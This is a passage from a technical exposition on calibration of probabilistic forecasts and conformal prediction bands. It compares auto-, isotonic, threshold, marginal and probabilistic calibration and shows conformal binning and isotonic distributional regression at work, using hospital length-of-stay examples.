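A may include everything in the patient's record, only the patient's group, or nothing. In the earlier example of mild and severe cases, the forecaster who issues the distribution for the patient's group is ideal relative to the group. The forecaster who gives every patient the overall distribution is ideal relative to an A that includes nothing.

A forecast is auto-calibrated if and only if it is ideal relative to some body of information. An auto-calibrated forecast is ideal relative to the information in the forecast itself. Conversely, a forecast F that is ideal relative to information A is auto-calibrated. Patients who receive the same F may differ in A, but their labels follow F at each value of A, so they also follow F across the whole group.

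Auto-calibration therefore does not require the forecaster to use all the available information. Being correct for each value of the object is a stronger requirement. Allen and colleagues cite a result by Holzmann and Eulert that extra information improves an ideal forecast's average score under any proper scoring rule. A scoring rule, such as the CRPS, is proper if no forecast scores better on average than the true distribution. But the result does not imply that an auto-calibrated forecast outscores every forecast with a weaker calibration property. For example, a forecaster who distinguishes mild from severe cases but gets the two distributions slightly wrong will easily outscore one who gives everybody the overall distribution.

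Auto-calibration is also hard to check. If the label has only two possible values, the forecast is a single probability, and one can group cases by it. For a real-valued label, almost every case has a different forecast, so there are no groups to examine. Resin and colleagues call the check very difficult, if not impossible, in regression.

### One threshold or one quantile at a time

Weaker definitions group cases by a single number taken from the forecast. A forecast is threshold calibrated if, for every t,

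P(Y ≤ t | F(t)) = F(t).

Of all the patients forecast to have a 30% probability of leaving within two days, 30% do so, even though their forecasts may otherwise differ.

Quantile calibration groups cases by a quantile instead. Let q be the α-quantile of F. The forecast is quantile calibrated if, for every α between 0 and 1,

P(Y < q | q) ≤ α ≤ P(Y ≤ q | q).

Among patients with a forecast median of four days, at most half stay less than four days and at least half stay four days or less. We need two inequalities because many patients may stay exactly four days.

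Marginal calibration puts all cases into one group. For every y, the average forecast probability must equal the true one:

E[F(y)] = P(Y ≤ y).

A hospital relies on marginal calibration when it adds up its patients' probabilities of staying more than nine days to estimate how many beds they will occupy. Threshold calibration implies marginal calibration, because averaging both sides of the threshold condition over all cases gives P(Y ≤ t) = E[F(t)].

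Marginal and probabilistic calibration each take a single plot to check. Threshold calibration needs a separate diagram for each threshold, and quantile calibration needs one for each quantile level.

### Isotonic calibration

Isotonic calibration lies between auto-calibration and the definitions based on a single number. Call one forecast larger than another if, at every y, it gives at least as high a probability that the label exceeds y. Now consider the problem of predicting whether the label exceeds y when only the forecast F is known. Under auto-calibration, the prediction with the smallest squared error is 1 − F(y). Isotonic calibration requires only that 1 − F(y) be the best prediction among rules that respect the order, which means that a larger forecast never gets a lower prediction. In symbols,

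P(Y > y | 𝒜(F)) = 1 − F(y) for every y,

where 𝒜(F) contains only events of the form "the forecast belongs to this set", for sets that include every forecast larger than any of their members.

For example, suppose stays last one, two or three days, and a hospital issues two forecasts equally often.

| Forecast | Forecast probability of 1, 2, 3 days | Actual share with 1, 2, 3 days |
|---|---|---|
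| Smaller | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.4, 0.6, 0 |
| Larger | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.6, 0.15, 0.25 |

The hospital is not auto-calibrated, because both forecasts give a 50% chance of leaving after one day, but 40% of patients with the smaller forecast and 60% of those with the larger one do so. It is still isotonically calibrated. A rule that respects the order of the forecasts cannot give patients with the larger forecast a lower probability of staying beyond one day, so the best it can do is give both groups the average, 0.5, as the forecasts already do. For stays beyond two days, the forecast probabilities of 0 and 0.25 are correct.

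If larger forecasts go with larger outcomes, isotonic calibration and auto-calibration are equivalent. Allen and colleagues point out that isotonic calibration has a practical advantage, because one can check it with an order-preserving regression of the outcomes on the forecasts. The regression pools forecasts of similar rank, so it does not need many cases with exactly the same forecast.

### Two definitions for forecasts with jumps

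For forecasts with jumps, probabilistic calibration has a strict form and a weaker one. In both, a random number V sets where in the jump the forecast's value at the label falls, and the resulting value must be uniformly distributed. The strict form requires V to be independent of the forecast and the label, while the weaker form, which is the definition by two inequalities, allows V to depend on them. Resin and colleagues call the weaker form weak probabilistic calibration and prove that it is equivalent to correct coverage, averaged over all cases, for every α-quantile q of the forecast: P(Y < q) ≤ α ≤ P(Y ≤ q).

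The limitation of the weak form is clearest when the label has only two values. Suppose a hospital forecasts whether a stay will last one day or longer. It gives half of its patients a 0.4 probability of a one-day stay and the other half 0.6. In fact, 80% of the patients with a forecast of 0.4 leave after one day, and only 20% of those with a forecast of 0.6 do. The forecasts rank the two groups in the wrong order but still satisfy the weak form, as the choice of V in the table proves.

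| Forecast for one day | Actual stay | Share of patients | Extent of the jump | Where V puts the value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | one day | 0.4 | 0 to 0.4 | 0 to 0.4 |
| 0.6 | one day | 0.1 | 0 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.5 |
| 0.4 | longer | 0.1 | 0.4 to 1 | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| 0.6 | longer | 0.4 | 0.6 to 1 | 0.6 to 1 |

Each group of patients fills a range whose length equals its share of patients, so the values are uniform overall. But this V depends on the outcome. For patients with a forecast of 0.6 who leave after one day, V has to lie between 2/3 and 5/6. An independent V would spread these patients' values evenly from 0 to 0.6, and the probability of a value of at most 0.4 across all patients would then be 0.47 instead of 0.4.

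These forecasts therefore do not satisfy strict probabilistic calibration. Gneiting and Ranjan prove in *Combining Predictive Distributions* that this condition is equivalent to auto-calibration when the label has two possible values.

The difference matters much less when the jumps are small. Under either definition, a uniformly distributed value lies within the jump at the label, so F(Y) differs from it by at most the height of the jump. If a forecast spreads its probability equally over 100 distinct points, each jump has height 0.01.

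### Which kinds imply which

Auto-calibration implies all the other kinds. It implies isotonic calibration because, given F, the probability that the label exceeds y is 1 − F(y), which increases as F increases in the stochastic order. It implies strict probabilistic calibration because, given F, the label is a random draw from F.

Isotonic calibration in turn implies threshold, quantile and weak probabilistic calibration. It implies threshold calibration because a regression that respects the order pools groups and gives each pool its average, so among cases that share a value of F(t), the outcome is at most t with that frequency. Isotonic calibration does not imply strict probabilistic calibration. In the example with the smaller and larger forecasts, the randomised value is at most 0.75 with probability 0.725, whereas strict calibration requires 0.75.

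Quantile calibration always implies the weak probabilistic form, since averaging its two inequalities over q gives the coverage condition. Deriving the strict form from quantile calibration, or either form from threshold calibration, requires forecasts that are smooth enough. Gneiting and Resin assume that every possible forecast is continuous and strictly increasing on one shared interval. F(t) then equals α exactly when the α-quantile of F is t, so the patients with F(t) = α are the same patients whose α-quantile is t. F(Y) is also at most α exactly when Y is at most the α-quantile, which makes F(Y) uniform across all patients. Their proof for threshold calibration also assumes only countably many possible forecasts, a condition they conjecture is unnecessary.

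An example by Resin and colleagues shows that, without smoothness, threshold calibration can fail to give correct coverage even for the median. Here is the example in terms of stays of one, two or three days.

| Share of patients | Forecast probability of 1, 2, 3 days | Actual share with 1, 2, 3 days |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 |
| 20% | 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 |
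| 20% | 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.1, 0.5 |

Every patient in the top two rows has a 0.75 forecast probability of leaving within two days. The actual share is 90% in the top row and 30% in the middle row, which averages to 75% because the top row has three times as many patients. The other forecast probabilities pass the same check, so the forecasts are threshold calibrated. The forecast median is one day for the top row and two days for the others. Only 46% of all patients stay no longer than their forecast median, so the forecasts fail even the weak form, which requires at least 50%.

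A similar example by Gneiting and Resin is both threshold and quantile calibrated but fails the strict probabilistic form. It uses the same three forecasts, now equally common, with actual shares of (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), (0.1, 0.5, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.1, 0.5). The randomised value is at most 0.5 with probability 0.45, whereas the strict form requires 0.5.

In the other direction, probabilistic calibration implies very little, not even marginal calibration. *Combining Predictive Distributions* gives a counterexample, the "unfocused" forecaster. The label is normal with mean μ and standard deviation 1, and μ varies from case to case as a standard normal variable. The forecaster knows μ but tosses a coin in each case and issues an equal mixture of the correct distribution and a copy shifted one unit up or down, depending on the coin.

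These forecasts are probabilistically calibrated because the two shifts offset each other. Let Φ be the standard normal distribution function, and measure everything from μ. The forecast with the upward shift reaches the level u at the point a where

½Φ(a) + ½Φ(a − 1) = u.

The forecast with the downward shift is ½Φ(y) + ½Φ(y + 1), which reaches u at a − 1. The label is below a with probability Φ(a) and below a − 1 with probability Φ(a − 1). The two shifts are equally likely, so F(Y) is at most u with probability ½Φ(a) + ½Φ(a − 1), which equals u.

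But the forecasts are too spread out on average. The true probability of a label above 2 is about 8%, while the average forecast probability is about 10%. Adding up these forecast probabilities over many cases would overestimate the number of such labels by about 30%, even though every prediction interval had its stated coverage.

Marginal calibration does not imply probabilistic calibration either. For example, we can forecast the next stay with the empirical distribution of four past stays, which gives each of them probability 1/4. If all five stays are IID, this forecast equals the true distribution function at every y on average over possible data sets, so it is marginally calibrated. However, the next stay is longer than all four past stays with probability 1/5, and the forecast gives this event probability zero.

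Gneiting and Ranjan conjectured that the two properties together are weaker than auto-calibration when there are three or more possible labels. Gneiting and Resin proved this with three equally common forecasts. Each forecast divides its probability among the first, second and third days, and spreads each day's share evenly over that day.

| Forecast probability of leaving on day 1, 2, 3 | Actual share leaving on day 1, 2, 3 |
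|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.5, 0.1, 0.4 |
| 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.1, 0.5 |

Each day has an average forecast probability of 1/3 and an actual share of 1/3, so the forecasts are marginally calibrated. F(Y) is also uniform. For example, it is at most 1/4 with probabilities 0.25, 0.1 and 0.4 in the three rows, which average to 1/4. However, 80% of the patients in the middle row leave on the second day, while the forecast probability is 50%. The forecasts are not threshold calibrated either, because only patients in the top row have a forecast probability of 0.625 of leaving within a day and a half, and 55% of them do.

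A forecaster who checks only the histogram of F(Y) and the average forecast would find nothing wrong here. The hospital could still plan its total number of beds well, but a doctor who told a patient in the middle row that they had a 50% chance of leaving on the second day would be badly wrong.

### Conformal forecasts need not be marginally calibrated

Conformal predictive systems are valid in the probabilistic sense, so their average forecast can still be wrong, and Vovk shows that this happens. His definition of marginal calibration averages the forecast over the data, the new object and the random number τ.

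Small errors arise even without objects. Let G(y) be the true probability of a label up to y. On average, n·G(y) past labels lie below y and τ is ½, so the Dempster–Hill forecast averages

(n·G(y) + ½)/(n+1).

With four past stays and G(y) = 0.9, this is 0.82. The error is at most half the band's thickness, and G(y) always lies between the band's average lower and upper edges.

Scores that depend on the object can cause much larger errors. Vovk's example has two possible objects, a and b, each with probability 1/2. The label is always −1 for a and always 1 for b, so the true probability that the label is at most 0 is 1/2. A case with label y has score y if its object is b and 3y + 2 if its object is a. Both scores increase with the label over the whole line, so the result is a proper conformal predictive system.

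Suppose there is one past case, independent of the new one. Its score is 3·(−1) + 2 = −1 if its object is a, and 1 if its object is b. To find the forecast at 0, we postulate a label of 0 for the new case, which gives it a score of 2 if its object is a and 0 if its object is b. The four combinations of past and new objects are equally likely.

| Past object | New object | Past score | New score | Band at 0 | Average over τ |
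|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | b | −1 | 0 | 1/2 to 1 | 3/4 |
| b | a | 1 | 2 | 1/2 to 1 | 3/4 |
| a | a | −1 | 2 | 1/2 to 1 | 3/4 |
| b | b | 1 | 0 | 0 to 1/2 | 1/4 |

The average forecast probability is (3/4 + 3/4 + 3/4 + 1/4)/4 = 5/8, compared with the true 1/2. Vovk also gives a version in which the data are exchangeable but not independent, and always contain exactly one case with each object. Then only the top two rows can occur, and the average is 3/4.

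With a single past case, the band is thick enough that the true value, 1/2, lies between its average edges of 3/8 and 7/8. But the error grows with more data. Suppose there are n past cases with the same scores. If the new object is b, the forecast at 0 still averages 1/2. If it is a, the postulated score of 2 exceeds every past score, so the forecast averages (n + ½)/(n+1). The overall average tends to 3/4 as n grows. With 100 past cases, the lower edge of the band averages 0.74, so the true value is well below the band.

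The poor score causes this. With many past cases, the forecast for a new case with object a puts about half of its probability at −1 and half at −1/3, although the label of a is always −1. Probabilistic calibration still holds because it depends only on the score of the true label, which is −1 for a and 1 for b, and these scores are exchangeable. It does not constrain the score at any other label, so the score there can be misleading.

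Nobody would choose this score in practice, and forecasts from a good regression model should be close to marginally calibrated. It would still be sensible for a hospital that adds up forecast probabilities to compare their average with the observed frequency. Bands guaranteed to contain an isotonically or auto-calibrated distribution do not have this problem, because that distribution is also marginally calibrated.

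### Calibration of the expected label

Petej and Vovk remark that perfect calibration and calibration in probability "are not comparable in general", meaning that neither implies the other. Calibration in probability is another name for probabilistic calibration. Auto-calibration implies probabilistic calibration, so the remark would be false if perfect calibration meant auto-calibration.

But their perfect calibration concerns a single number S, which estimates the expected label. S is perfectly calibrated if

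S = E(Y | S).

If a hospital estimates a stay of five days for a group of patients, those patients stay five days on average. As with auto-calibrated distributions, S has this property exactly when it is the expected label given some information. Petej and Vovk note that some authors also call this property auto-calibration, so the remark is easy to misread.

A distribution can have a calibrated mean without being probabilistically calibrated. If stays are spread evenly between 0 and 10 days and the forecast is always spread evenly between 4 and 6 days, the mean is right, but 80% of stays fall outside the forecast's range.

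The reverse can happen as well. *Combining Predictive Distributions* gives an example with two equally common forecasts, which match the smaller and larger forecasts from the isotonic example if the labels are again one, two and three days. The actual shares of patients staying one, two and three days are now 0.75, 0.25 and 0 for the smaller forecast, and 0.25, 0.375 and 0.375 for the larger one. These forecasts are probabilistically calibrated in the strict sense, but their means don't match the average stays. The smaller forecast has a mean of 1.5 days, and its patients stay 1.25 days on average. The larger one has a mean of 1.75 days, and its patients stay 2.125 days on average.

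An auto-calibrated distribution has both properties, since labels that follow F also have the mean of F. If the label can only be 0 or 1, its expected value is the probability of a 1, which determines the whole distribution. Perfect calibration, auto-calibration and strict probabilistic calibration are therefore equivalent for such labels, so the remark applies only to labels with at least three possible values.

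## Bands that contain a strongly calibrated forecast

A conformal predictive system ranks scores, which guarantees only probabilistic calibration. Stronger guarantees come from a method first developed for binary labels. Gavrilopoulos and Ziegel (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for expectation-calibrated predictions*, trace this method to the Venn predictors that Vovk and colleagues introduced in 2004.

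### Venn predictors

Suppose a hospital forecasts whether a patient will stay longer than a week. It sorts patients into categories, for example by severity, and 7 of the 19 past patients in the new patient's category stayed longer than a week. A Venn predictor adds the new patient to the category and computes the share of long stays twice, once for each possible outcome. The share is 7/20 = 0.35 if the new patient's stay is short and 8/20 = 0.40 if it is long. The forecast is this pair of probabilities.

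The probability that uses the true outcome is perfectly calibrated. Suppose we know the 20 patients and their outcomes, but not which one is the new patient. By exchangeability, the new patient is equally likely to be any of them, so the probability that the new patient has a long stay is the share of long stays among the 20, which is the forecast.

The hospital can't tell which of the two probabilities this is until the patient has left or the week is over. If it always issued the higher one, it would overestimate the frequency of long stays by at most 0.05 on average.

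In 2014 Vovk and Petej introduced Venn–Abers predictors, which use isotonic regression to form the categories, so that patients with similar predicted probabilities fall in the same category.

### From calibration on the data to calibration on a new case

Allen and colleagues extend this idea to real-valued labels and to several kinds of calibration. They start with a procedure, a rule that takes a list of cases, ignores their order, and returns a distribution function for each object on the list. In-sample calibration again means calibration for a case drawn at random from the list, and it must hold for every list. This is much easier to achieve than calibration on new cases, because the procedure is given the labels of the cases on the list.

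The band again comes from trying every possible label. Let F_t be the procedure's forecast for the new object when that object joins the n past cases with the trial label t. The edges of the band are the lowest and highest of these forecasts:

lower edge at y = inf over t of F_t(y), upper edge at y = sup over t of F_t(y).

The Dempster–Hill band is the case in which the procedure returns the empirical distribution of all the labels.

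The main theorem covers three kinds of calibration: probabilistic calibration, isotonic calibration and auto-calibration. If the n+1 cases are exchangeable and the procedure is calibrated in-sample in one of these senses, the band contains a forecast of the new label that is calibrated in the same sense.

The strongly calibrated forecast is F_t with t equal to the true label. We call it the hidden forecast, F*. It lies within the band because the true label is one of the trial labels. To show that it is calibrated, suppose again that we know the n+1 cases but not which is the new one. The new case is then a random draw from the list, and F* is the procedure's forecast for it. In-sample calibration applies here, so F* is calibrated given the list. Averaging over all possible lists then shows that F* is calibrated without that condition.

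Probabilistic calibration follows by averaging over the lists. On every list, F*(Y) is below u with probability at most u, so the same is true overall. The same argument gives the other inequality.

If we know both the list and the forecast F* that the new case received, the probability that the new label is at most y is F*(y). This is true for every list, so the probability is still F*(y) if we know only F*, which is what auto-calibration requires.

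Isotonic calibration concerns the best prediction among rules that respect the order of the forecasts. Two conditions characterise it. The first applies to any set of forecasts that, for each forecast it contains, also contains every larger one. Among cases with forecasts in such a set, labels above y must be no more frequent than the forecasts imply. Otherwise, raising the predictions for the whole set would improve them while respecting the order. The second condition is that, among cases with the same value of F*(y), the frequency of labels above y must match the forecast exactly. Both conditions compare averages over cases, so if they hold on every list, they hold overall.

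The procedure may also use parameters that the forecaster estimated from separate data, such as those of a regression model that orders the patients. The n cases are then the calibration set, and the proof is unchanged.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The forecaster cannot compute F*, because it depends on the label to be forecast. For the Dempster–Hill band, and for the binning and isotonic bands below, F* follows the lower edge of the band below the true label and the upper edge from the label onward.

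The guarantee can also hold for a useless band. A procedure that gives every case on the list its own label with probability 1 is auto-calibrated in-sample, and its F* is a perfect forecast that puts all its probability on the true label. But F_t puts all its probability on t, so the band runs from 0 to 1 at every y. The quality of F* is therefore a poor guide to the quality of the band. Gavrilopoulos and Ziegel similarly observe that a hidden prediction of the mean can have a smaller squared error than the true conditional mean, because it contains information about the true label.

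Allen and colleagues point out that if the band is thin, any distribution in it is close to F*. Being close is enough for probabilistic calibration, since the error in coverage is at most about the thickness of the band, but it isn't enough for auto-calibration. Suppose a hospital has 100 IID past stays and issues the function along the middle of the Dempster–Hill band as its forecast. This function is within about 0.01 of F*. However, it reveals the 100 past stays and nothing about the new one, so among cases that receive this forecast, the new stay follows the true distribution. The forecast differs from that distribution by its sampling error, which at the median is about five times the thickness of the band.

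F* is just as far from the true distribution. It is auto-calibrated only because the new stay is one of the 101 stays that define it, which is not true of any distribution the hospital could issue. So even though the band contains an auto-calibrated forecast, users who read an issued forecast as a frequency must allow for sampling error as well as the thickness of the band.

The prediction intervals that the forecaster issues from the band have a coverage guarantee. The widest interval that the band allows contains the corresponding interval of F*, whatever the true label is. Allen and colleagues prove that if the procedure is auto-calibrated, the widest 90% interval covers the label with probability at least 90% given F*. With isotonic calibration, the label falls below the interval with probability at most 5% given the 5% quantile of F*, and above it with probability at most 5% given the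 95% quantile.

### Auto-calibration requires bins

Every procedure that is auto-calibrated in-sample sorts the cases into bins and forecasts the empirical distribution of the labels in each bin. To see why, note that a list of m cases receives at most m different forecasts, so we can group the cases into bins that each share one forecast F. Auto-calibration requires that, for a case drawn at random from such a bin, the label is at most y with probability F(y). That probability is the share of labels in the bin that are at most y, so F must be the empirical distribution of those labels.

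Conversely, every binning is auto-calibrated, even if two bins have the same empirical distribution, because their union then has it too. A smooth forecast, such as a normal distribution fitted by regression, cannot be auto-calibrated in-sample.

Allen and colleagues call the resulting band conformal binning. The forecaster finds the new object's bin and computes the Dempster–Hill band from the past labels in it. If the bins depend only on the objects or on separate data, a bin with m past cases gives a band of thickness 1/(m+1). Bins may also depend on the labels, but then changing the trial label can move cases between bins, so the thickness has no simple formula.

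The older Mondrian predictive systems also work within bins, but Allen and colleagues note that they guarantee only probabilistic calibration inside each bin.

With 1,000 calibration cases, the forecaster has to choose between many different forecasts and a thin band. The table assumes bins of equal size. The error is the typical difference between the forecast and the bin's true distribution function at the median. The last column gives the highest coverage that a bounded interval between past labels can guarantee.

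| Past cases per bin | Number of bins | Thickness | Typical error at the median | Highest coverage of a bounded interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1/1,001 | 0.016 | 99.8% |
| 100 | 10 | 1/101 | 0.05 | 98% |
| 10 | 100 | 1/11 | 0.16 | 82% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1/2 | 0.5 | none |

A bin with no past cases gives a band from 0 to 1. A bounded 90% interval needs 19 past cases in its bin, so 1,000 cases can support such intervals in at most 52 bins.

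There is an exact relation between the number of bins and the thickness. Suppose the n+1 cases, including the new one, occupy K bins. The new case is in a bin of M cases with probability M/(n+1), and the thickness there is 1/M. Each bin therefore contributes 1/(n+1) to the average thickness, which is

K/(n+1).

Doubling the number of different forecasts doubles the average thickness, no matter how the forecaster draws the bins. In practice, sampling error will usually limit the number of bins before thickness does. With 100 bins, for example, the thickness is 0.09 but the typical error at the median is 0.16.

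The choice of bins does not affect validity, but the forecasts are more useful when patients in the same bin have similar distributions of stays. Allen and colleagues group similar objects with k-means clustering, which assigns each object to the nearest of k centres. They also describe a method by Nouretdinov and colleagues (2018) that uses separate data to fit an increasing regression of the labels on a one-dimensional score, then takes the flat stretches of the fitted line as bins.

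### Isotonic distributional regression

Bins treat two patients as either identical or unrelated. Isotonic distributional regression (IDR), which Henzi, Ziegel and Gneiting published in 2021, needs only an ordering of the patients by some score, such as predicted length of stay. It assumes that patients with higher scores tend to stay longer, and fits the forecasts that agree best with the data under this assumption.

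For each threshold y, give every patient on the list a 1 if the stay was at most y and a 0 otherwise. IDR looks for the probabilities F_i(y) that minimise

the sum over i of (F_i(y) − [1 if y_i ≤ y, otherwise 0])²,

subject to the condition that a patient with a higher score never has a higher probability of leaving by y. With a one-dimensional score, the solution comes from pooling. Go through the patients in order of their score, and wherever the values rise from one patient to the next, replace them by their average. Repeat this until the values never rise. Each patient's forecast is then the average of the zeros and ones in the patient's pool.

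Conformal IDR applies the trial-label construction to this procedure. It is easiest to compute when the forecaster has fitted the score on separate data. Suppose a regression model predicts 3.5 days for a new patient and there are eight calibration patients.

| Patient | A | B | C | D | New | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted stay (days) | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
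| Actual stay (days) | 2 | 1 | 6 | 3 | ? | 4 | 9 | 5 | 12 |

Two IDR fits are enough to compute the band, even though its definition involves a fit for every trial label. The score, and so the order of the patients, does not depend on the trial label, and raising one patient's label can only lower the fitted probabilities. A trial label below all the past ones therefore gives the upper edge of the band, and one above them all gives the lower edge.

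Consider the threshold of 4.5 days. Patients A, B, D and E left by then, and C, F, G and H did not.

- If the new stay is very short, the values in order of predicted stay are 1, 1, 0, 1, **1**, 1, 0, 0, 0, with the new patient in bold. The values rise after patient C, so C joins D, the new patient and E in a pool with average 3/4.
- If the new stay is very long, the values are 1, 1, 0, 1, **0**, 1, 0, 0, 0. Patients C and D form a pool with average 1/2, and so do the new patient and E.

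The forecast probability of a stay of at most 4.5 days is therefore between 0.5 and 0.75. The other thresholds work in the same way.

| Length of stay y (days) | Forecast for F(y) |
|---|---|
| below 1 | 0 to 0.2 |
| between 1 and 3 | 0 to 0.33 |
| between 3 and 4 | 0 to 0.67 |
| between 4 and 6 | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| between 6 and 9 | 0.5 to 1 |
| between 9 and 12 | 0.75 to 1 |
| above 12 | 0.8 to 1 |

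The band is 0.67 thick, while a split conformal system's band would be 1/9 thick for the same eight patients. If the new patient stays 7 days, the hidden forecast follows the lower edge up to 7 days and the upper edge afterwards, so it gives probability 0.5 to a stay of 4 days and 0.5 to a stay of 7 days.

For a label with only two values, conformal IDR is the Venn–Abers predictor. At each threshold y, it is the Venn–Abers predictor for the event that the stay is at most y. According to Allen and colleagues, Nouretdinov and colleagues considered combining such predictors over all thresholds, but argued that the result might fall as y rises. Allen and colleagues disagree. If the order of the patients is the same at every threshold, raising y can only change a patient's outcome from 0 (stay longer than y) to 1 (stay at most y). This never lowers a fitted probability, so neither edge of the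 band falls.

### Why the order does not have to be right

The isotonic guarantee holds even if patients with higher scores do not tend to stay longer. In-sample calibration is a property of the fit to a given list, and proving it requires no assumption about how the list arose. The fitted probability in each pool is the share of patients in the pool who left by y, and the fit minimises the squared error among all rules that respect the order. The theorem therefore requires only exchangeability.

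A poor score makes the forecasts less informative. Suppose the model ranks patients exactly backwards, so that those with the longest predicted stays leave first. At every threshold, the zeros come before the ones, so all the patients fall into a single pool. The hidden forecast becomes the distribution of all n+1 stays, which is calibrated but does not depend on the objects.

If the score orders the distributions correctly, then under some regularity conditions IDR converges to the true distribution of the label given the score as n grows. If it does not, IDR still converges, but to the closest approximation that respects the score's order.

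### How thick the isotonic band is

The conformal IDR band is thick when the new patient's predicted stay is near either end of the range, because few calibration patients lie on one side. If r calibration patients have a higher predicted stay than the new one, the lower edge never rises above r/(r+1), which is 4/5 in the example. If s patients have a lower predicted stay, the upper edge never falls below 1/(s+1). A bounded 90% interval therefore requires at least 19 calibration patients on each side. For the patient with the longest predicted stay, the lower edge is 0 at every y, and the thickness is 1.

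Allen and colleagues prove that, if the objects have a total order, the gap between the edges at any fixed y is on average at most

14 · n^(−1/6).

Since the gap can never exceed 1, this bound is informative only if n exceeds 14^6, or about 7.5 million. It guarantees an average gap of at most 0.1 only when n reaches about 7.5 trillion.

The proof shows that the gap is small on average if there are few pools. At a fixed threshold, each case has a value of 0 or 1, and the gap is the change in the new case's fitted probability when its value switches. If the new case is d places from the relevant end of its pool, counting itself, this change is at most 1/d, so it can be large only near the ends of pools. The new case is equally likely to be anywhere on the list, so if there are few pools, it is rarely near an end.

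The number of pools never exceeds about 3n^(2/3). Different pools have different averages, and the average of q zeros and ones is a fraction with denominator q. Few fractions have small denominators, so most pools must be large.

Allen and colleagues combine these facts by dividing each pool into two parts and using one crude bound for each. Adding up the values of 1/d exactly gives a better result from the same facts. In a pool of M cases, the cases with value 0 all have different distances d, so their contributions add up to at most 1 + ln M, and the same is true of the cases with value 1. With k pools, the average gap is therefore at most

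(2k/(n+1)) · (1 + ln((n+1)/k)).

This bound, like the average thickness of binning, is roughly proportional to the number of different values, up to a logarithmic factor. In the worst case, with 3(n+1)^(2/3) pools, it is 0.83 for 10,000 cases and 0.27 for a million. The published bound is still 1.4 at a million cases.

Any better rate requires fewer pools, which takes assumptions about the data. Allen and colleagues cite a result by Groeneboom that the expected number of pools is of order n^(1/3) under some conditions, including that the score orders the patients correctly. They conclude that their bound then improves to order n^(−1/3). The formula above improves to order n^(−2/3) · ln n. With 1,000 cases and 10 pools, it gives 0.11.

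They also state that their proof yields a lower bound of n^(−1/3) on the expected thickness, but they do not derive it separately. The bound cannot hold for every distribution of the data, because if all patients have the same score, conformal IDR is the Dempster–Hill band, which has a thickness of only 1/(n+1). At most, it could describe the least favourable data.

These results are about the average gap at one fixed y, which can be much smaller than the thickness, the largest gap over all y. Suppose the score determines the length of stay exactly, and the new patient's neighbours on the list stayed 4.0 and 4.1 days. For y between 4.0 and 4.1, everyone with a lower score has a 1 and everyone with a higher score has a 0, so the new patient's fitted probability can be either 0 or 1. The thickness is therefore 1, the maximum, no matter how many cases there are. But with 1,000 cases, the average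 gap at the median stay is only 0.014. The band still locates the new stay to within a fraction of a day, so a large thickness does not always mean a vague forecast.

### Later results: expected values and changing distributions

Two studies from 2026 apply the same construction to a single number, the expected label. Gavrilopoulos and Ziegel prove, with the same proof as for distributions, that a prediction of the mean is calibrated in-sample exactly when it sorts the cases into bins and predicts the average label of each bin.

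When labels are real-valued, one case in a bin of M can change the share of labels at or below y by at most 1/M, but it can change the average label by any amount. If the trial label can be any real number, the interval for the mean is therefore the whole real line.

Petej and Vovk solve this by limiting extreme labels, a technique called Winsorizing. In the simplest version, they replace a new label that falls outside the range of the calibration labels with the nearest calibration label. With 999 calibration cases, the new label stays unchanged with probability at least 99.8%. They compute an interval from two isotonic regressions of the labels on a model's predictions. For any IID data, this interval always contains a perfectly calibrated estimate of the limited label's expected value.

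Gavrilopoulos and Ziegel instead let the trial label t run only over a conformal prediction set for the new label. If this set covers the label with probability 95%, the resulting interval contains the hidden calibrated mean with probability at least 95%. For fixed bins, the width of the interval is the width of the prediction set divided by M, the number of cases in the bin including the new one. If the prediction set runs from 1 to 21 days, the interval for the mean is 0.2 days wide in a bin of 101 cases and 1.8 days wide in a bin of 11.

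They also prove that the average width of a version with isotonic regression shrinks to zero if the number of pools grows no faster than about n^(1/3). They have to assume this growth rate because the argument about fractions works only for labels that are zeros and ones. With real-valued labels that increase with the score, every case can be its own pool. This problem doesn't affect the bound for conformal IDR, which treats each threshold separately.

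Accepting a small probability of failure can give narrower intervals even when the labels are bounded. Gavrilopoulos and Ziegel tested their method on 678,013 French motor insurance policies, each with 0 to 4 claims. Intervals based on a 99% prediction set were often much narrower than intervals that allow every number of claims, even where there were many similar policies.

*Generalized Conformal Predictive Systems Under Distributional Shifts* (2026) extends the theorem about distributions to data that are no longer exchangeable because their distribution has changed in a known way. The extension covers probabilistic, isotonic and auto-calibration.

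### Which guarantees one band can combine

A single band can contain a forecast that meets every definition of calibration from marginal calibration to auto-calibration, because auto-calibration implies the others. The Dempster–Hill band contains such a forecast and has a thickness of 1/(n+1), but it gives every patient the same forecast.

Forecasts that differ between patients come with a thicker band or a weaker calibration guarantee. With binning, the average thickness is proportional to the number of different forecasts. The Least Squares Prediction Machine can give every patient a different forecast and still has a thickness of 1/(n+1), but it guarantees only probabilistic calibration. Conformal IDR lies in between. Its pools can differ from one threshold to the next, so it can issue many more different forecasts than there are pools at any one threshold, but its hidden forecast is isotonically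 calibrated and not necessarily auto-calibrated.

In the table, n is the number of past cases used for calibration.

| Method | Calibration of the hidden forecast | Thickness | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster–Hill band | Auto-calibration, and so all the others | 1/(n+1) | The same for every object |
| Conformal predictive system, such as the LSPM | Probabilistic | 1/(n+1) | Can differ for every object |
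| Residual Distribution Predictive System | Probabilistic | No fixed value; very large if one extreme label can move the model | Can differ for every object |
| Conformal binning | Auto-calibration, and so all the others | 1/(m+1) with m past cases in the bin | One for each bin |
| Conformal IDR | Isotonic, and so threshold, quantile, marginal and weak probabilistic | Depends on the object, up to 1; average gap at each y at most 14n^(−1/6) | Change with the score |
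| Venn–Abers predictor (labels 0 and 1) | Auto-calibration, and so all the others | The difference between its two probabilities | Change with the score |

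## Validity for each kind of case, and accuracy in the long run

The bands described so far are right on average over all patients, or over the patients who receive the same forecast. A patient would usually prefer a forecast that is right for patients with the same age, severity and history.

A method is object-conditionally valid if its coverage is right at each value x of the object:

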